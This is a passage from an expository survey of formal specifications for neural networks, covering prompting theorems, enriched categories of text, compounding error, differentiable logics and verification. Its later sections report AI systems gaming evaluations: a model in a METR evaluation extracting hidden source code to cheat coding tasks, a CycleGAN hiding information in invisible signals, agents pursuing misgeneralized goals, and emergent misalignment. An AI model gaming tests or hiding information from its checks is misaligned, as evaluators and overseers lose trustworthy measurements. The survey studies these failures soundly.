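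In the conference version, Yuan concluded that CLIP could create new images because its network is invertible. In the revision, Yuan claims only that CLIP can represent new images, and adds that producing a picture requires a separate decoder.

### Rotated pictures

Yuan's example of a weak pretraining objective comes from earlier work on images. A program rotates each picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to predict the angle. The arrows of the category are these rotations, so they connect a picture only to rotated copies of itself.

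Suppose the data are two pictures of dogs and one of a cat, each in four orientations, for twelve inputs in total. Then $\mathrm{Hom}(P, -)$ has one element at each of the four orientations of the picture in $P$ and none at the other eight inputs. To recognise dogs, we need one element at each of the eight dog inputs and none at the four cat inputs. No choice of $P$ gives this pattern, so a prompt can pick out a particular dog but not dogs in general. Giving the same single answer to all twelve inputs isn't representable either, although fine-tuning could achieve it.

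In the conference version, Yuan stated that prompting cannot solve classification after this kind of pretraining, and acknowledged that the claim looks odd because networks pretrained on rotations do work for classification. The claim is compatible with those results only because a network that gets some inputs wrong hasn't solved the problem in Yuan's sense. The revision states that the rotation objective alone doesn't guarantee success.

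The weaker claim is correct, and a simple example shows why without category theory. A network whose representation contains only the angle has zero error on the pretraining objective. But it can't tell an upright dog from an upright cat, and no prompt or fine-tuning on top of that representation can change this. Real networks evidently represent more than the angle. What else they represent depends on the architecture, the data and gradient descent, which the theorem leaves out.

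Next-word prediction is a much more informative objective. A network has to distinguish any two texts that people continue differently, and texts can contain questions and instructions as well as descriptions. Yuan concludes that, in general, a more informative objective gives a category with more structure, so the model can solve more downstream tasks.

### Why the probabilities matter

Yuan considers using the prompt "repeat the following sentence:" to count words. If the input is "hello", the correct answer is 1, but a model that follows the prompt returns "hello". The definitions in the revision don't exclude this prompt, even though it is clearly wrong for the task.

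The reason is that each set $\mathrm{Hom}(P, X)$ for a language model is either empty or has exactly one element. That element carries a label, the probability distribution over what comes after $X$. An isomorphism of sets ignores labels and compares only the number of elements, so the set containing 1 is isomorphic to the set containing "hello". If a job has exactly one correct answer for every input, then every prompt solves it. (This consequence is not in the paper.)

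The same problem affects contrastive learning, which trains a network to place similar pictures close together and different ones far apart. Yuan's category for it has exactly one arrow from any picture to any other, which is the difference between their positions. Every arrow has an inverse, so all pictures are isomorphic, however far apart they are.

Yuan presumably intends the labels to match as well. But then the theorem for language models is almost a restatement: a prompt solves a job if and only if the model gives the right distribution of answers after that prompt. This is true but doesn't help determine which jobs have such a prompt.

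An account that predates Yuan's keeps the probabilities. Bradley, Terilla and Vlassopoulos (2021), in *An enriched category theory of language*, replace the set of arrows between two texts by a number. The objects are texts, and the relation from $x$ to $y$ is $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability that $y$ continues $x$. It is 0 if $y$ doesn't contain $x$. As an illustration, they give "red firetruck" a probability of 0.02 after "red", and "red idea" a probability of 0.00001. A category whose relations are numbers from 0 to 1 is said to be enriched over the unit interval, and it has to satisfy

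$$\pi(x \mid x) = 1, \qquad \pi(y \mid x)\, \pi(z \mid y) \leq \pi(z \mid x).$$

Multiplication takes the place of composition. Suppose a model gives "green" a probability of 0.2 after "we drink", and "tea" a probability of 0.6 after "we drink green". The product, $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$, equals the probability of "green tea" after "we drink". The product can be smaller than the direct probability if the final text doesn't continue the middle text. For instance, "green salad" can continue "green" but not "green lantern", so the product through "green lantern" is 0.

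The rows of the earlier table now contain probabilities:

| | we drink | we drink green | we drink green tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| we drink | 1 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| we drink green | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| we drink green tea | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Bradley and colleagues propose that a text's row is its meaning, in line with the linguistic view that words with similar contexts have similar meanings. A version of the Yoneda lemma also holds for such rows. The comparison of a row $f$ with a row $g$ is the smallest value of $g(c)/f(c)$ over all texts $c$, where a ratio counts as 1 if it is larger than 1 or if $f(c)$ is 0. With the middle row as $f$ and the top row as $g$, the ratios are $0.2/1$ and $0.12/0.6$. Both equal 0.2, the probability of "we drink green" after "we drink". The rows therefore contain the original probabilities, so two models that give "green" different probabilities have different rows.

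Rows can also be combined by operations similar to "and", "or" and "implies". In the simpler version without probabilities, "red" implies "blue" in the context of "French flag" if every text that contains "French flag" and "red" also contains "blue". This implication is about what people write, so a single article about the French flag that mentions only the red stripe would make it false.

### The magnitude of a category of texts

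Bradley and colleagues took the probabilities as given, whereas *The magnitude of categories of texts enriched by language models* (Bradley and Vigneaux, 2025) constructs them by multiplying a model's next-token probabilities, with an end marker and a maximum length. Every model that writes one token at a time gives such a category. The composition rule holds by construction, even for a model with random weights, so it can't be used to distinguish a good model from a bad one.

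Their main result concerns a number that does vary between models. The magnitude of a category generalises the number of elements in a set. To compute it here, raise every probability in the table to a fixed power $t > 0$, invert the resulting matrix and add up the entries of the inverse. Bradley and Vigneaux show that this gives

$$\mathrm{Mag}(t) = N_{\text{out}} + \sum_x \Big(1 - \sum_a p_x(a)^t\Big),$$

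where $N_{\text{out}}$ is the number of possible outputs, $x$ ranges over the texts that the model can still continue, and $p_x(a)$ is the probability of the token $a$ after $x$.

A minimal example is a model that either writes "yes" or stops immediately. It has two possible outputs and only one text to continue, the empty one.

| Probability of "yes" | Magnitude at $t = 2$ | Slope of the magnitude at $t = 1$ |
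|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.18 | 0.325 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.693 |

For $t > 1$, the magnitude grows with the model's uncertainty. At $t = 1$, the magnitude equals the number of outputs for every model, but its slope is the sum of the Shannon entropies (the standard measure of uncertainty) over all texts the model can continue. Perplexity is also closely related to the matrix entries. In the earlier example, the perplexity of "green tea" after "we drink" is $1/\sqrt{0.12} \approx 2.89$, the reciprocal of the corresponding entry at $t = \frac12$.

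The magnitude measures uncertainty but not accuracy. A model that always writes "yes" and one that always stays silent both have magnitude 2, whichever reply is correct. The magnitude also gives every text the same weight, including nonsense that nobody would type. Bradley and Vigneaux point out that a related quantity, categorical diversity, can give more weight to probable texts.

Nobody could compute the full sum directly for a large language model, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words already allows a trillion three-word prompts. Bradley and Vigneaux also define the magnitude for just the texts that extend a given prompt, which would be practical for a few tokens at a time.

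### What one could measure

Yuan, like Bradley and Vigneaux, argues by proof and reports no original experiments. Bradley and Vigneaux cite a 2024 paper by Tian Yu Liu and colleagues, *Meaning representations from trajectories in autoregressive models*, as experimental support for reading a text's continuations as its meaning. That support applies to the rows of probabilities, not to Yuan's theorems about prompting.

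Researchers could test those theorems on a dataset Yuan mentions, which has 100,000 sentences and is small enough for a network to learn almost perfectly. They could train several networks on it, list downstream tasks with and without a representing text, and see where prompting fails. They would first have to replace isomorphism of sets with a comparison of probabilities, since otherwise almost any prompt would pass. Even then, success on an unrepresentable task wouldn't refute the theorem, because Yuan asks only what the pretraining objective guarantees, and a network may learn more than that.

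Assuming zero pretraining error, like idealising networks as variable functions, sets aside whether gradient descent finds a solution, and it reveals little about how the model represents its data. The conference version explicitly allows an ideal model to memorise every relation in its category, so a perfect score on one dataset implies nothing about the model's performance on other texts.

Yuan further assumes that the objects and relations are free of noise. Two breeds of husky are different even if their photographs look alike, and the framework leaves the ambiguity of the photographs to a later step. This assumption omits something important about text, because a language model meets its objective perfectly when it reproduces the probabilities in its training text, mistakes included. Suppose 85 per cent of the texts that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and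 15 per cent with "Sydney". If the model samples from its predictions, it will answer "Sydney" 15 per cent of the time. A model that always answered "Canberra" would be more useful but have a higher pretraining loss.

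## Do trained networks inherit what their objectives imply?

As Fan and colleagues present it, the view that tasks determine behaviour assumes that training reaches zero loss, but real training usually stops at a small positive loss. Anyone applying the view to a real network therefore has to know how much small errors can grow, whether the network satisfies the equations in the intended way, and what it does with unfamiliar inputs.

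### Small errors in a chain of networks

Suppose a specification calls for a function $f$ followed by a function $g$, and training produces the approximations $\hat f$ and $\hat g$, whose largest errors are $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$. The error of the composite depends on these errors and on the Lipschitz constant $L$ of $\hat g$, which measures how strongly $\hat g$ magnifies differences between its inputs. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) defines $L$ as the largest possible ratio of the distance between two outputs to the distance between their inputs. Multiplication by 5, for example, has a Lipschitz constant of 5.

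To bound the total error, compare both composites with $\hat g(f(x))$, which is what the trained second network would return if the first one were exact:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\lVert \hat g(\hat f(x)) - g(f(x)) \rVert
&\leq \lVert \hat g(\hat f(x)) - \hat g(f(x)) \rVert + \lVert \hat g(f(x)) - g(f(x)) \rVert\\
&\leq L\,\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2.
\end{aligned}
$$

If the constant is 5 and each network's error is 0.02, the total error is at most $5 \cdot 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.12$. A third network of the same kind raises the bound to $5 \cdot 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.62$. The errors reach both bounds exactly when, for example, each stage should multiply its input by 5 but the trained version also adds 0.02.

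For $n$ stages with the same $L$ and $\varepsilon$, the bound is $\varepsilon(L^n - 1)/(L - 1)$, or $n\varepsilon$ if $L = 1$. *Heterogeneous Interaction Modeling With Reduced Accumulated Error for Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction* (2024) proves this by induction for a model that predicts movements one step at a time, using each prediction as the input for the next. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, it gives these values:

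| Lipschitz constant | 2 stages | 3 stages | 10 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.035 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.62 | about 48,800 |

Researchers call this growth the compounding error phenomenon, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that it also occurs outside reinforcement learning. When the bound is huge, small errors at each stage no longer guarantee a small final error, though the actual error may still be small.

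Errors accumulate in the same way in proofs that rewrite diagrams. Each step replaces part of a diagram with something that training has made approximately equal, and whatever comes after that part can magnify the difference. For instance, PutPut and GetPut together imply Undoability. Both steps of that proof replace a whole expression, so nothing comes after it to magnify the error, and if the two equations each hold to within 0.02, Undoability holds to within 0.04. The proof that autoencoding refines energy minimisation can magnify errors because it applies the encoder to both sides of an equation. In the earlier two-weight example, applying the encoder magnified a small error a thousandfold.

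An equation can also hold between two learned processes that are both wrong. *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) discusses networks that replace several steps of a detailed computation with one learned step. A composition loss compares one long learned step with two short ones, much as the definition of a functor compares $F(g \circ f)$ with $F(g) \circ F(f)$. Suppose the correct process doubles a number at every step, while the network returns the number unchanged. The long step then matches the two short ones, so the composition loss is zero.

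### Averages and rare inputs

The bound uses the largest error on any relevant input, whereas a loss is usually an average. On a scale from 0 to 1, a classifier that gets one image in 10,000 completely wrong and the rest exactly right has an average error of 0.0001 but a largest error of 1. If the average is 0.02, as many as 2 per cent of the inputs can have the maximum error. Testing on fresh data from the same source doesn't bound the largest error either. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) point out in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that such a test supports a guarantee only about aggregate performance.

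Composition can make a rare failure common, because the first network determines which inputs the second receives. Let $g(z) = 5z$, and suppose $\hat g$ is trained on inputs between 0 and 1. It matches $g$ exactly on these inputs, so its training loss is zero, but its output drops from 5 to 0 as $z$ rises from 1 to 1.01 and stays at 0 for larger $z$. If $\hat f$ returns 1.02 where $f$ would have returned 1, the composite returns 0 instead of 5. The error would be at most 0.1 if $\hat g$ had the same Lipschitz constant as $g$, but the drop gives $\hat g$ a constant of 500, which cannot be detected from its training data.

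*Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* derives the bound differently, by comparing both composites with $g(\hat f(x))$. This derivation needs only the Lipschitz constant of the correct function $g$, which may be known, but $\varepsilon_2$ must cover the error of $\hat g$ at the input it actually receives. Here that input is 1.02, where the error is 5.1. *Foundations of Stochastic Lexical Calculus* (2026) instead measures the errors at exact intermediate values and uses the Lipschitz constants of the approximations. Both derivations require knowing something about the trained network beyond its performance on its own data. Formal verification can sometimes provide this information.

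Tasks have an advantage here because the loss directly measures the error of any composite that appears in their equations. When training uses Undoability, for example, the second put receives the images that the first put actually produced. A bound is necessary only for composites that don't appear in the equations, such as ten edits in a row.

### A photograph hidden in a map

A network that does well on its equations may still satisfy them in an unintended way, as researchers found soon after CycleGAN was introduced. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One generator, $G_0$, turned photographs into maps, and the other, $G_1$, turned maps into photographs. The reconstruction loss trained them to satisfy $G_1(G_0(x)) = x$ for each photograph $x$.

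A map leaves out roof colours and individual trees, so many different photographs fit the same map. But the reconstructions were nearly identical to the originals, even for photographs the network had not seen in training. One reconstruction included the pattern of black dots on a white roof in the original photograph, although the generated map was plain grey at that spot. Chu and colleagues saw this with nearly every photograph and on other datasets.

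The generated map contained the missing details in variations too faint to see. Such variations can hold a lot of information. If each pixel in a 100-pixel grey patch can be unchanged or one brightness level lighter or darker, the patch can take $3^{100}$ forms, about $5 \times 10^{47}$, which all look the same to a person.

Chu and colleagues tested this explanation by damaging the maps:

- Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 was enough to change the reconstructions almost as much as any noise they tried.
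- Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction.
- Noise that varied smoothly across neighbouring pixels had little effect, so most of the information was in fine differences between pixels.

They also pasted a tree into a photograph at two different places and recorded how each tree changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, $G_1$ produced a photograph with both trees.

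Gradient descent finds such signals easily. Chu and colleagues could start from almost any map and compute a barely visible change that made $G_1$ return a photograph of their choice. That search minimises $\lVert G_1(y) - x \rVert$ over maps $y$, and the reconstruction loss trains $G_0$ towards a very similar goal. They therefore interpret CycleGAN training as teaching $G_0$ to produce adversarial examples for $G_1$, and $G_1$ to respond to them. The change required for a convincing result shrank during training, which supports this interpretation.

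The idealised equations do not predict this outcome. A perfect discriminator would detect the hidden signal, because real maps lack it. If it forced generated maps to match real ones exactly, and real maps contain less information than photographs, no generator could also satisfy the reconstruction equation, so the equations would have no common solution, as with blue-circleness. The trained network instead reconstructed photographs almost perfectly from maps that looked realistic. Better optimisation of the reconstruction loss alone would only have made the hidden signal more useful.

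Chu and colleagues suggest adding a fourth channel to the map so that $G_0$ has somewhere else to store the missing information, much like the complement that Fan and colleagues later added to the put operation. Chu and colleagues also warn more generally about losses that compose networks, because one network can exploit another's sensitivity to small changes. Most of the tasks described so far involve such compositions.

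### Equal scores, different networks

The toy autoencoder's data determined the product $ab$ but neither weight on its own. D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of situation underspecification. A training procedure can return many networks that score equally well on data like its training data but may behave differently on other data.

One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. An infected person infects $\beta$ others per day at first and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. In the early stages, the number of infections grows at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early data determine only this difference. The values $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ both give a rate of 0.2 and fit the early data equally well. But at the peak of the epidemic, the model has about 30 per cent of the population infected at once with the first pair of values, and about 5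 per cent with the second.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, from a single pretrained version. They tested all the copies on ordinary photographs and on photographs that a program had heavily altered. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

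| Test photographs | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |

The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, and their small differences there poorly predicted their accuracy on the altered ones. The differences between copies matter more here than the drop in accuracy. If misleading training data alone were responsible, it should have affected every copy similarly, but the random seed influenced how accurate a network was on pixelated photographs.

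The language model BERT gave similar results. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 100 versions to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent. But the versions differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about occupations. The correlation between a version's gender associations and US employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

### Capable pursuit of the wrong goal

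A network may also remain competent on unfamiliar inputs while doing something other than what its designers wanted. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in reinforcement learning, where a network chooses actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Its best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the trained agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

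The reward was correct throughout, but "reach the coin" and "run to the right" describe the same behaviour on the training levels, so the reward couldn't distinguish them. A task likewise can't distinguish behaviours that differ only outside its input distribution, because its equation has to hold only on that distribution.

In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Langosco and colleagues then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Nobody had specified whether colour or shape mattered, so the agent's consistent preference must have come from the network and the training method.

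Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$. In each example, the model asks the user for two unknown values before answering. Gopher generalised correctly to one and three unknowns, but when the expression was $6 + 2$, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The examples fit both "ask for what you don't know" and "always ask something first", even though the prompt included an instruction to answer once all the values were known.

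A network can fail to learn the distinction even when its training data contains it. In a grid game by Shah and colleagues, agents earn rewards for eating apples, lose points when monsters catch them, and can collect shields for protection. An agent trained on games of 25 steps, when monsters are almost always around, kept collecting too many shields in longer games after the monsters had gone, even though it had eaten apples in training and had never been rewarded for a shield. Agents trained on games of 100 steps did not have this problem.

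### Evidence from 2026

These experiments are between four and nine years old, and most of the networks are small by current standards. More recent work on language models also finds behaviour that the training objective doesn't specify. One example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of data behaves badly on a broad range of other questions. The fine-tuning loss depends only on the narrow data, so it doesn't determine how the model should answer the other questions.

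In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning, hoping to find a run that fitted the data equally well but left the model better aligned in general. They found no strong example, but the models' internal activity on the evaluation questions before this fine-tuning could predict detailed alignment scores after it.

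This complicates the use of repeated training as a test. With the image classifiers, different seeds gave different behaviour, which showed that the loss didn't fully determine it. Here, different schedules failed to produce the better behaviour the researchers were looking for, although the loss allowed it. Runs may agree because they share a starting point, so agreement isn't enough to show that the objective determined the behaviour.

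The same difficulty affects measuring what models can do. In June 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

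GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had evaluated with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how one scores such attempts:

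| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
| Discard | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours |

METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. An automatic test is a small specification that requires a program's output to equal the expected output, and a copied answer satisfies it. But METR measured a finished model and didn't report its training objectives, so the result shows a gap between a score and what it was meant to measure, not how training produced the cheating. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR states that the review changed none of its conclusions.

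None of these studies tested a categorical specification. The closest is the study of CycleGAN, whose loss can be written as a task. The others show that in ordinary machine learning, correct objectives and good scores can leave a network's behaviour undetermined. A network still learns a specification written as diagrams through a loss, data and gradient descent, so the specification would need some additional feature to avoid the same problems.

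### Bigger models, more equations and stricter architectures

Fan and colleagues argue that treating networks as perfect approximators is "increasingly true-in-practice" as data and computing power grow. This is plausible for the errors in the composition bound. Larger models can also perform better on unfamiliar inputs, as BiT did on every kind of altered photograph. But a network that can represent more functions can also represent more unintended solutions. The spread between copies was smaller for BiT than for ResNet-50 on pixelated photographs, but larger on photographs with altered contrast. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that underspecification may account for a larger share of the remaining errors as models grow.

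For scale to support the thesis, researchers would need more than lower loss. They would have to show that as models trained on the same equations from independent starting points get larger, their outputs outside the training data come to match each other and the intended function. They would also have to measure both the worst and the average error.

Another reply is that modellers can add an equation whenever they find a loophole, which is the "legalistic" method of Fan and colleagues. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) does something similar for CycleGAN, which it uses to make artificial microscope images of cell nuclei for training other networks. It adds a filter that removes fine detail, where the hidden signal is. Networks trained on the resulting images became better at outlining nuclei.

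Additional data can have the same effect as an additional equation. In CoinRun, moving the coin to a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports success with an agent that kept learning in the test levels without any reward information, though that agent no longer relied on its original training alone. It is hard to know in advance how much variety is enough. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the corner of a maze, and it kept using the location as a guide until the cheese's position varied over quite a large region.

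The equations added to make a manipulator strong also make it harder to train. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because PutPut has put on both sides, so the target moves whenever the weights change. The discriminator has a similar effect. Another problem is that one can only exclude the loopholes one finds. METR raises a related concern that if future models show much less undesirable behaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection. Defenders of this reply would have to show that after some number of additions, the remaining solutions are all acceptable and training can still find one.

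Architecture can exclude solutions without any training, as the two-weight map did. D'Amour and colleagues also see a need for ways to constrain training towards suitable solutions, and their results suggest that such constraints need not reduce ordinary accuracy. Choosing the right constraint is difficult, as in the earlier example of the editor that changes a shape's colour and flips the image from left to right.

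Suppose we build `put` so that mirroring the input always mirrors the output. The flipping editor satisfies this constraint because flipping and mirroring are the same operation. Suppose instead that shifting the input must shift the output by the same amount. If a square is three pixels left of the centre, the flipping editor returns it three pixels right of the centre. If we first shift the square one pixel right, the editor returns it only two pixels right of the centre. The output has moved left instead of right, so the shift constraint excludes this editor.

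But it allows an editor that moves every shape one pixel right when it becomes green and moves it back when it changes to another colour. The mirror constraint excludes this editor, because in a mirrored image the shape would have to move left. An editor that swaps large and small shapes whenever they become green or stop being green satisfies both constraints. For simple shapes, a designer could keep adding constraints until only the intended editor remained. To do the same for faces, someone would first need a complete list of what a smile should leave unchanged.

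## Can a trained network be proved to meet its specification?

A network with a low average loss can still fail in rare cases, so ruling out such failures requires examining the trained network itself. Programs called verifiers do this. A verifier takes a network with fixed weights, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set, including inputs nobody has collected, or to find an input that violates it.

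### One property in three forms

A common property to check is robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change its class. Take a network with one input,

$$s(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$ is a function that many networks apply between their linear maps. The network puts $x$ in class A if $s(x) \geq 0$ and in class B otherwise. Since $s(0) = 1$, it puts 0 in class A. It is robust at 0, for changes of up to $\varepsilon$, if

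$$\text{for every } x:\quad (-\varepsilon \leq x \;\text{ and }\; x \leq \varepsilon) \;\Rightarrow\; 0 \leq s(x).$$

*Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar formula, which limits the change in the network's output to a chosen amount $\delta$.

To train a network towards this formula, we can use a loss that penalises a single $x$ in the range by $\max(0, -s(x))$. This penalty is zero if the condition holds and otherwise equals the shortfall. The condition must hold for every $x$, but we can't try infinitely many inputs during training. We can pick some at random, or start from one and follow the gradient towards a larger penalty. Suppose $\varepsilon = 1.001$. The network then fails above 1 and below $-1$, which is about 0.1 per cent of the range. About 90 per cent of the time, a hundred random inputs will all miss these failures, and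 the measured loss will be zero. Following the gradient would find a failure quickly here, but in a larger network the search can get stuck at an input where the penalty is higher than at nearby inputs but not the highest in the range.

To check the formula, a verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an $x$ between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ with $s(x) < 0$. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.6$. Each ReLU is then between 0 and 0.6, so $s(x)$ is at least $1 - 0.6 - 0.6 = -0.2$. This bound is too loose to rule out a counterexample, because it allows both ReLUs to be 0.6 at once, which can't happen. The verifier then splits the range at 0. If $x$ is between 0 and 0.6, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = 0$ and $s(x) \geq 0.4$. The other half gives the same bound, so the two calculations prove the property for every $x$ in the range. The best tools in the annual competition for verifiers combine sharper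 bounds with this kind of splitting, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### Differentiable logics

Most specifications contain several conditions, so a loss has to combine their penalties. A differentiable logic is a general rule for translating formulas into losses. Ślusarz and colleagues expressed six of these logics in a common language and compared them. Several represent truth by a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true), which training tries to raise. They differ in how they translate "and":

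| Logic | Translation of "A and B" | Improving either part always helps | "A and A" equals A | Grouping doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | The smaller value | No | Yes | Yes |
| Product | The product | Yes | No | Yes |
| Łukasiewicz | $a + b - 1$, or 0 if that is negative | No | No | Yes |
| DL2 | The sum of the penalties | Yes | No | Yes |
| STL | An average that favours the smaller value | Yes | Yes | No |

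(The sixth logic, Yager, generalises Łukasiewicz and has the same entries in the last three columns.)

In the Gödel logic, "and" takes the minimum, so 0.4 and 0.8 combine to 0.4, and raising the 0.8 doesn't improve the loss. In the product logic, stating a condition twice changes the loss, although it doesn't change the specification. In STL, a version of signal temporal logic, the value of "A and B and C" depends on the grouping, so "and" has to apply to the whole list at once. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024) therefore defines "and" for lists of any length and leaves implication out of its syntax, even though robustness is naturally written as an implication.

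Peter Varnai and Dimos Dimarogonas, who developed the STL translation, suggested that no logic can satisfy all three laws. Ślusarz and colleagues found that their proof fails in the common language, and left the claim as a conjecture. For "and" applied to two positive truth values, a short argument settles it. (The argument is not in the paper.) Suppose that all three laws hold, and write $\wedge$ for "and" and $m$ for $0.4 \wedge 0.8$. Because improving either part helps, $m$ is less than $0.8 \wedge 0.8$, which equals 0.8. For the same reason, $0.4 \wedge m$ is less than $0.4 \wedge 0.8$, which is $m$. But regrouping gives

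$$0.4 \wedge m = 0.4 \wedge (0.4 \wedge 0.8) = (0.4 \wedge 0.4) \wedge 0.8 = 0.4 \wedge 0.8 = m,$$

a contradiction. A designer must give up at least one of the laws.

"For every" causes a similar problem. Requiring conditions A and B for every input should be the same as requiring A for every input and B for every input. Suppose A has a penalty of 1 at one input, B has a penalty of 1 at another, and all other penalties are zero. DL2 gives 1 if it adds the penalties at each input and then takes the largest sum, but 2 if it takes the largest penalty for each condition and then adds them. Only the Gödel logic avoids such differences in general.

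A false formula can also get a perfect score. In the Łukasiewicz logic, the false statement $5 \leq 4.5$ has a truth value of about 0.54. The translation of "or" adds truth values, up to a maximum of 1, so "$5 \leq 4.5$ or $5 \leq 4.5$" gets a perfect score. Ślusarz and colleagues prove that this can't happen in the Gödel, product and DL2 logics. But even in those logics, a true formula can get a low score, and a perfect score on sampled inputs doesn't guarantee anything about other inputs.

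*A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) treats some of the missing laws as features of a different kind of logic. It extends the common syntax with connectives from substructural logics, which restrict how often an argument can use a premise. In such a logic, "A and A" need not equal A, much as a string diagram can't duplicate a wire unless it has a copying dot. DL2's original truth values are also connected to the Lawvere metric spaces used in learning diagrams, since they run from 0 to infinity and combine by addition, like distances along a path.

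It is still unclear which translation from logic to loss trains the best networks. Ślusarz and colleagues trained a small two-layer network on MNIST with different logical losses, varying the weight of each relative to cross-entropy. The trends in accuracy and constraint satisfaction were broadly in line with earlier work. They call these tests preliminary, and they sampled inputs at random instead of searching for those that most violate the constraint, so the comparison is weak evidence for choosing one logic over another.

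### Writing the property once

If an engineer writes the training loss and the verifier's query separately, they may end up describing different properties. The Vehicle language avoids this by generating both from one specification. The robustness property for the small network looks roughly like this:

```
@network  score : Tensor Real [1] -> Tensor Real [1]

@property robust =
  forall x . (-0.6 <= x ! 0 and x ! 0 <= 0.6) => 0 <= score x ! 0
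```

The expression `x ! 0` picks out the first entry of `x`. *Vehicle* (2022) introduced a compiler that turns such specifications into queries for the verifier Marabou, and then into code for Agda, a proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step). Ślusarz and colleagues added the translation into losses. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) covers the whole process from training to proof, with a choice of proof assistants.

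The proof assistant is useful because a network is often one part of a machine. Suppose a network steers a car. A verifier may show that the steering stays within certain limits whenever the car is near the centre of its lane. Whether the car stays in the lane also depends on its speed and how it responds to the steering. An engineer can use the verified limits as one step in a proof about the car, without putting millions of weights into that proof. Vehicle stores the verifier's result, so rechecking the larger proof doesn't require running the verifier again. The conclusion therefore depends on both the verifier and the model of the car being correct.

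### Verification as rewriting diagrams

A verifier's query can also become an equation between string diagrams. Boisseau and Piedeleu (2021), in *Graphical Piecewise-Linear Algebra*, present a diagrammatic language for relations made up of finitely many linear pieces. It can express every network whose only nonlinear function is ReLU. The absolute value, the maximum and ReLU can each be defined from any of the others, for example

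$$\max(x, y) = x + \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \frac{x + |x|}{2}.$$

For the small network, the useful equation is

```
x ──●──────────[ ReLU ]───[   ]
    │                     [ + ]──     =     x ──[ abs ]──
    └──[ ×(−1) ]──[ ReLU ]─[   ]
```

The network therefore computes $1 - |x|$, which is at least 0.4 when $x$ is between $-0.6$ and 0.6. The rewrite replaces the verifier's two-case split.

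In general, we can join diagrams for the range of inputs, the network and the condition $s(x) \leq 0$. If the combined diagram describes the empty relation, there is no counterexample. The language's rewrite rules are complete, meaning that whenever two diagrams describe the same relation, some sequence of rewrites turns one into the other. Every true property that the language can express therefore has a proof by rewriting.

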